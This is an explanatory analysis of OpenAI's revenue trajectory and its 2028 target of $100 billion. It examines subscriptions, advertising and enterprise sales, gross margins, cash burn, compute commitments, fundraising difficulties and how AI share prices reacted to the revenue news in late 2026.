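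On the second reading, AI is on its way to automating much of the economy, and its growth will not slow as that of earlier industries did. Each further year of rapid growth would be evidence for this view, but such growth cannot continue for long without transforming the economy. You and Bye calculate that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years, though they call this calculation very naive.

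Which reading is right depends partly on whether better models keep bringing in new uses or the market simply fills up.

The figures since August fit the first reading better. Combined annualized revenue was about $131 billion at the end of October (using $50 billion for OpenAI and $81 billion for Anthropic), up 25% in roughly three months. At that rate, revenue would multiply by about 2.4 in a year, far slower growth than earlier in 2026. Growth in combined quarterly revenue also slowed, from 75% in the second quarter to 48% in the third. You and Bye had already noticed signs of a slowdown within the year, though they cautioned that the dates and amounts were too uncertain for precise calculations.

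OpenAI could still meet its 2028 target if growth slows gradually. Growth typically slows from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% and later to 20–30%, according to You and Bye. If OpenAI has revenue of $35 billion in 2026, doubles it in 2027 and grows by 50% in 2028, it will reach $105 billion. If growth drops straight to 50% in 2027 and 30% in 2028, it will reach only $68 billion.

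## What $100 billion would require of customers, and what a shortfall would do

Burnham considered three ways OpenAI could find enough customers by 2028 to grow at these rates. It could sell more ChatGPT subscriptions, take advertising and shopping revenue from Google, Meta and Amazon, or charge employers for AI that makes workers more productive or replaces them. OpenAI expected about half of its 2028 revenue to come from ChatGPT, according to The Decoder.

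At the standard price of $20 a month, a ChatGPT subscriber pays $240 a year, so $50 billion in revenue would take about 208 million subscribers. Netflix ended 2024 with 302 million subscribers and had revenue of $39 billion that year. ChatGPT could reach $50 billion with fewer subscribers than Netflix, but each would have to pay nearly twice as much.

OpenAI is almost halfway to 208 million subscribers. In early December 2026 it announced that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. About one user in twelve pays, and reaching 208 million subscribers without adding users would require about one in six to pay.

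The growth rate is harder to determine. OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers in February, but Faisal points out that this figure covered only consumer plans, while the new one also includes business plans. OpenAI has not said how many subscribers each type has. To average 208 million subscribers over 2028, OpenAI would have to double its current total by about the middle of that year, growing nearly 60% a year.

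The calculation also depends on price. ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan, launched in the US at $8 a month, and reaching $50 billion at that price would take 521 million subscribers. If the total stayed at 100 million, each subscriber would have to pay about $42 a month. The average is probably close to $20 for now, since OpenAI's consumer revenue of roughly $5.1 billion in the third quarter equals what 85 million people would pay at that price.

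### Advertising and shopping

Advertising has the advantage of already being a large market. In 2024, the last full year before Burnham wrote, Google sold $265 billion of advertising, Meta $161 billion and Amazon $56 billion, according to their annual reports. If the other half of OpenAI's $100 billion came entirely from advertising, it would equal about a tenth of those three companies' combined ad sales that year.

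OpenAI has only just started selling advertising in ChatGPT. The $3 billion annualized figure is extrapolated from one shopping day, so OpenAI sold about $8 million of advertising that day. Retailers advertise most heavily around such days, so a normal day's sales would give a lower figure.

Even if the $3 billion figure is right, it comes to $2.50 a year for each weekly user. Meta earned about $48 in 2024 for each person who used its apps daily. Daily users are worth more to advertisers than weekly ones, but the gap is still wide. OpenAI would need about $21 per weekly user to earn $25 billion from its present audience. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho estimated in the January 2026 Epoch newsletter *Can AI companies become profitable?* that advertising could add $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any growth in users. The top of that range is less than a third of $50 billion.

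If OpenAI took a 3% commission on each purchase, customers would have to spend $333 billion through ChatGPT to generate $10 billion in revenue. That is more than a quarter of all US online retail sales in 2024.

### Selling to employers

Burnham thought the market for workers' productivity was larger than the other two but harder to earn revenue from within three years. US employers spent about $15 trillion on wages and benefits in 2024, and $50 billion would be a third of one percent of that. But it would exceed the $38 billion in revenue that Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, had in its 2025 financial year. It would also be more than half of the $88 billion Microsoft took in from selling its office software and related cloud services to organizations.

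This supposedly difficult market grew fastest in 2026. After the doubling in the third quarter, enterprises account for most of OpenAI's sales, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026). Coding agents created much of the demand across the industry. By May, demand for computing for coding and other agents had raised the hourly price of renting AI chips by about 30% during the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

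Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion, much of it from businesses, suggests that the market is already large enough to supply the other $50 billion OpenAI would need. OpenAI's problem is winning a big enough share. It is less clear how far demand extends beyond programming. Agents that can take on large projects, or that automate office work broadly, could bring another rise in revenue, according to You and Bye.

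These sources of revenue overlap because employers can buy ChatGPT subscriptions for their staff. OpenAI's count of 100 million includes those subscriptions, so adding a separate estimate for enterprise sales would count some customers twice.

### Revenue as evidence of adoption and profit

Even coming close to $100 billion would show strong demand for AI, as The Decoder noted. Payment is better evidence of demand than user numbers, because people don't keep paying for something they find useless. You and Bye add that AI revenue would probably keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving, because many potential customers don't use them yet.

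But revenue can understate how much people use AI. Eleven in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pay nothing, yet serving free users took 40–50% of the computing power OpenAI used to run its models in 2025, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Falling prices have the same effect, since customers can do more work for the same bill.

OpenAI's revenue can also rise without any new adoption of AI. A retailer that moves its advertising from Google to ChatGPT adds to OpenAI's sales, as does a software company that switches from Anthropic's coding agent to OpenAI's. Adding up the sales of all AI companies only partly corrects for this, because some of them resell each other's models and the same revenue is counted twice. You and Bye report that the research newsletter Exponential View removed this double counting and estimated that generative AI's annualized revenue was about $175 billion in June 2026.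 This total is a better guide to adoption than OpenAI's revenue alone, because OpenAI could miss its 2028 target while AI use grew quickly if customers went to its rivals.

Revenue is an even poorer guide to profit. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the costs of everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. Revenue was about $6 billion. The computing needed to run the models cost $4 billion, leaving a gross margin of around 30%, well below the 60–80% typical of software companies. Staff pay of $1 billion, marketing of $0.5 billion and administration of $0.2 billion used up nearly all of the rest. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which probably pushed it into a loss.

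Those costs exclude research. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, more than twice the gross profit it made over the next four. Competitors caught up too quickly for OpenAI to recover the money. The estimate involves a lot of guesswork, especially in dividing staff pay between research and operations, and Epoch lowered it in March 2026 after receiving new information.

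At the same margin, $100 billion in revenue would leave $30 billion for all other costs, including salaries, marketing and research. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development alone in 2025, by the same estimate. But the margin could improve, because running a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year. Sevilla and colleagues consider profits "very possible" and note that Uber lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year, 2023.

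OpenAI's losses have grown along with its revenue. It lost $21 billion in 2025, and its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about $13.5 billion. That quarter it spent roughly $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on much higher revenue, with positive cash flow of $2.6 billion. An AI company can evidently grow fast and nearly break even, so OpenAI's losses are due in large part to its own spending decisions.

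### The spending that depends on OpenAI's revenue

Much of that spending is on compute. In the four weeks before Burnham's article, OpenAI announced deals with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for 26 gigawatts of data centre capacity. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Burnham put the implied spending at about $1.3 trillion within a decade, which matches the $50 billion per gigawatt commonly estimated at the time. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $130 billion a year, more than OpenAI's projected revenue for 2028.

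OpenAI would have to pay part of this from revenue, or from loans based on its revenue. Some of its suppliers also have a direct stake in its success. Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the data centres were built, and AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. The Decoder reported that if revenue fell short, OpenAI might have to reconsider the chip deals, which would affect the many companies tied to them.

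Burnham drew on the economics writer Noah Smith to explain how this could cause wider damage. Smith argues that a technology can prove as valuable as its builders hoped and still cause a crash if the value arrives later than lenders need it.

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 10% interest to buy chips and must repay the loan in four equal yearly payments of about $3.2 billion. The chips earn $1 billion in the first year, $2 billion in the second, $4 billion in the third and $6 billion in the fourth. That totals $13 billion, enough to cover the $12.6 billion in payments. But the company is $2.2 billion short in the first year and will default unless someone lends it more. If lenders refuse, they may also lend less to similar companies. Chip orders then fall, and even companies with sound plans can run out of money.

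The US railways are a precedent. In 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, and many railway companies then defaulted. The tracks remained useful for decades, but AI chips become outdated much faster, which makes delay more costly. According to Epoch AI, what a dollar of AI chips can do has historically improved by about 30% a year. At that rate, if customers arrive four years late, the chips bought for them will compete with new ones that do nearly three times as much for the same money.

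Burnham said he did not know how large the margin for error was. The contracts are mostly private, so outsiders cannot see which payments OpenAI could postpone or cancel. Its stated spending plans have also varied widely. OpenAI had cited commitments of more than $1.4 trillion over the coming years, but in February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030, as Ghaffary reported. The two figures cover different periods, so the lower one isn't necessarily a cut. By July OpenAI planned to spend $856 billion on compute, according to Stan. That was 43% more than in February, while its 2030 revenue forecast had risen about 25%.

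Despite these sums, OpenAI directly accounts for a fairly small share of the AI industry. Epoch AI estimates that it used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, and the large cloud companies were paying for much of it from their own profits. If OpenAI cut its purchases, those companies could use some of the freed capacity themselves, but firms that had borrowed to build data centres specifically for OpenAI would be in a weaker position.

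### Cash and fundraising in late 2026

OpenAI's finances came under pressure in 2026, although its revenue for the year was on course to beat an earlier forecast by about 16%. The company expected its cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds the cash taken in, to reach $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In February it had forecast $25 billion for 2026, as 杨 reports, so the new figure was 80% higher. It had burned $8 billion in 2025. Large compute contracts accounted for much of the outflow, along with the development of a custom chip and a consumer device.

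OpenAI held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, and a source told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. At $40 billion a year, those sums would last between two and a half and just over three years.

That assumes revenue of $105 billion in 2027. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and OpenAI had to pay for all its planned computing, its cash burn would rise to about $95 billion. If it could drop the computing that the missing customers would have used and keep its gross margin at 30%, the burn would rise to only about $57 billion. With $130 billion and no new funding, OpenAI could continue for 16 months in the first case and a little over two years in the second. Its margin for error is unknown, and much of it therefore depends on how far its compute contracts let it scale back.

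New funding has been harder to get. In September 2026 OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and gave investors more time to commit, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. About $11 billion had come in by the start of December. The full $20 billion would cover less than half of the year's cash burn. OpenAI could borrow, but that would be expensive because it has no credit rating from the major agencies, as Dina reports.

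Investors had complained about the speed of the spending and the lack of clear financial information, according to Landymore. But OpenAI was also raising money while AI shares were falling amid worries about spending and possible regulation. Anthropic's listing gave investors another way to buy into AI, at a lower price relative to sales. Anthropic's market value of about $1.4 trillion was 17 times its annualized revenue, while OpenAI's valuation was 25 times its own. Anthropic books sales gross, which makes this gap look larger than it is.

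The difficult funding round supports Burnham's view that OpenAI depends on investors' confidence in its growth. It is less serious than the crisis Smith described, because shareholders, unlike lenders, cannot demand their money back. Debt is a greater risk for cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Oracle, which have borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI and other customers.

### The falls in AI shares

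Investors in those companies react to news about OpenAI's revenue. AI shares fell on 8 October 2026 after the Financial Times corrected the $70 billion figure (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*), although OpenAI had not lost any customers that day.

Shares fell more sharply on 4 December, after news that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed flat for two months. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, fell 12%, and its competitors Nebius and Iren fell 11% each. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, the three companies in the chip deals Burnham discussed, each fell about 8%, according to Deutscher's *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (2026). South Korea's main share index, which includes large makers of memory chips, fell 5.2%, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its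 Own Target* (2026).

OpenAI was only one cause of Nvidia's fall. The same day, the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss a deadline for filing its quarterly results, and US regulators were already looking into possible accounting problems at the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had testified before a Senate committee the day before. No one can say how much of the fall came from OpenAI's sales and how much from Nvidia's own problems.

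The fall in cloud shares is somewhat better evidence of a link to OpenAI, but investors may have been worried about more than OpenAI's ability to pay. Shares in Nebius and Iren fell almost as much as CoreWeave's, even though the largest contracts the two companies announced in 2025 were with Microsoft. Investors may have taken OpenAI's results as a sign of weaker demand for AI computing in general. However, Anthropic's shares ended the day 4% higher, which suggests some investors expected it to gain the customers OpenAI was failing to win.

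Lower share prices make it harder for these companies to raise money, but that is much milder than the outcome Burnham warned about, in which OpenAI abandons its chip deals and the damage spreads through the industry. OpenAI's July plan, however, increased its spending on compute. Idle data centres would be a more direct warning sign. In early December, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental prices for Nvidia's chips, only months after those prices had been rising.
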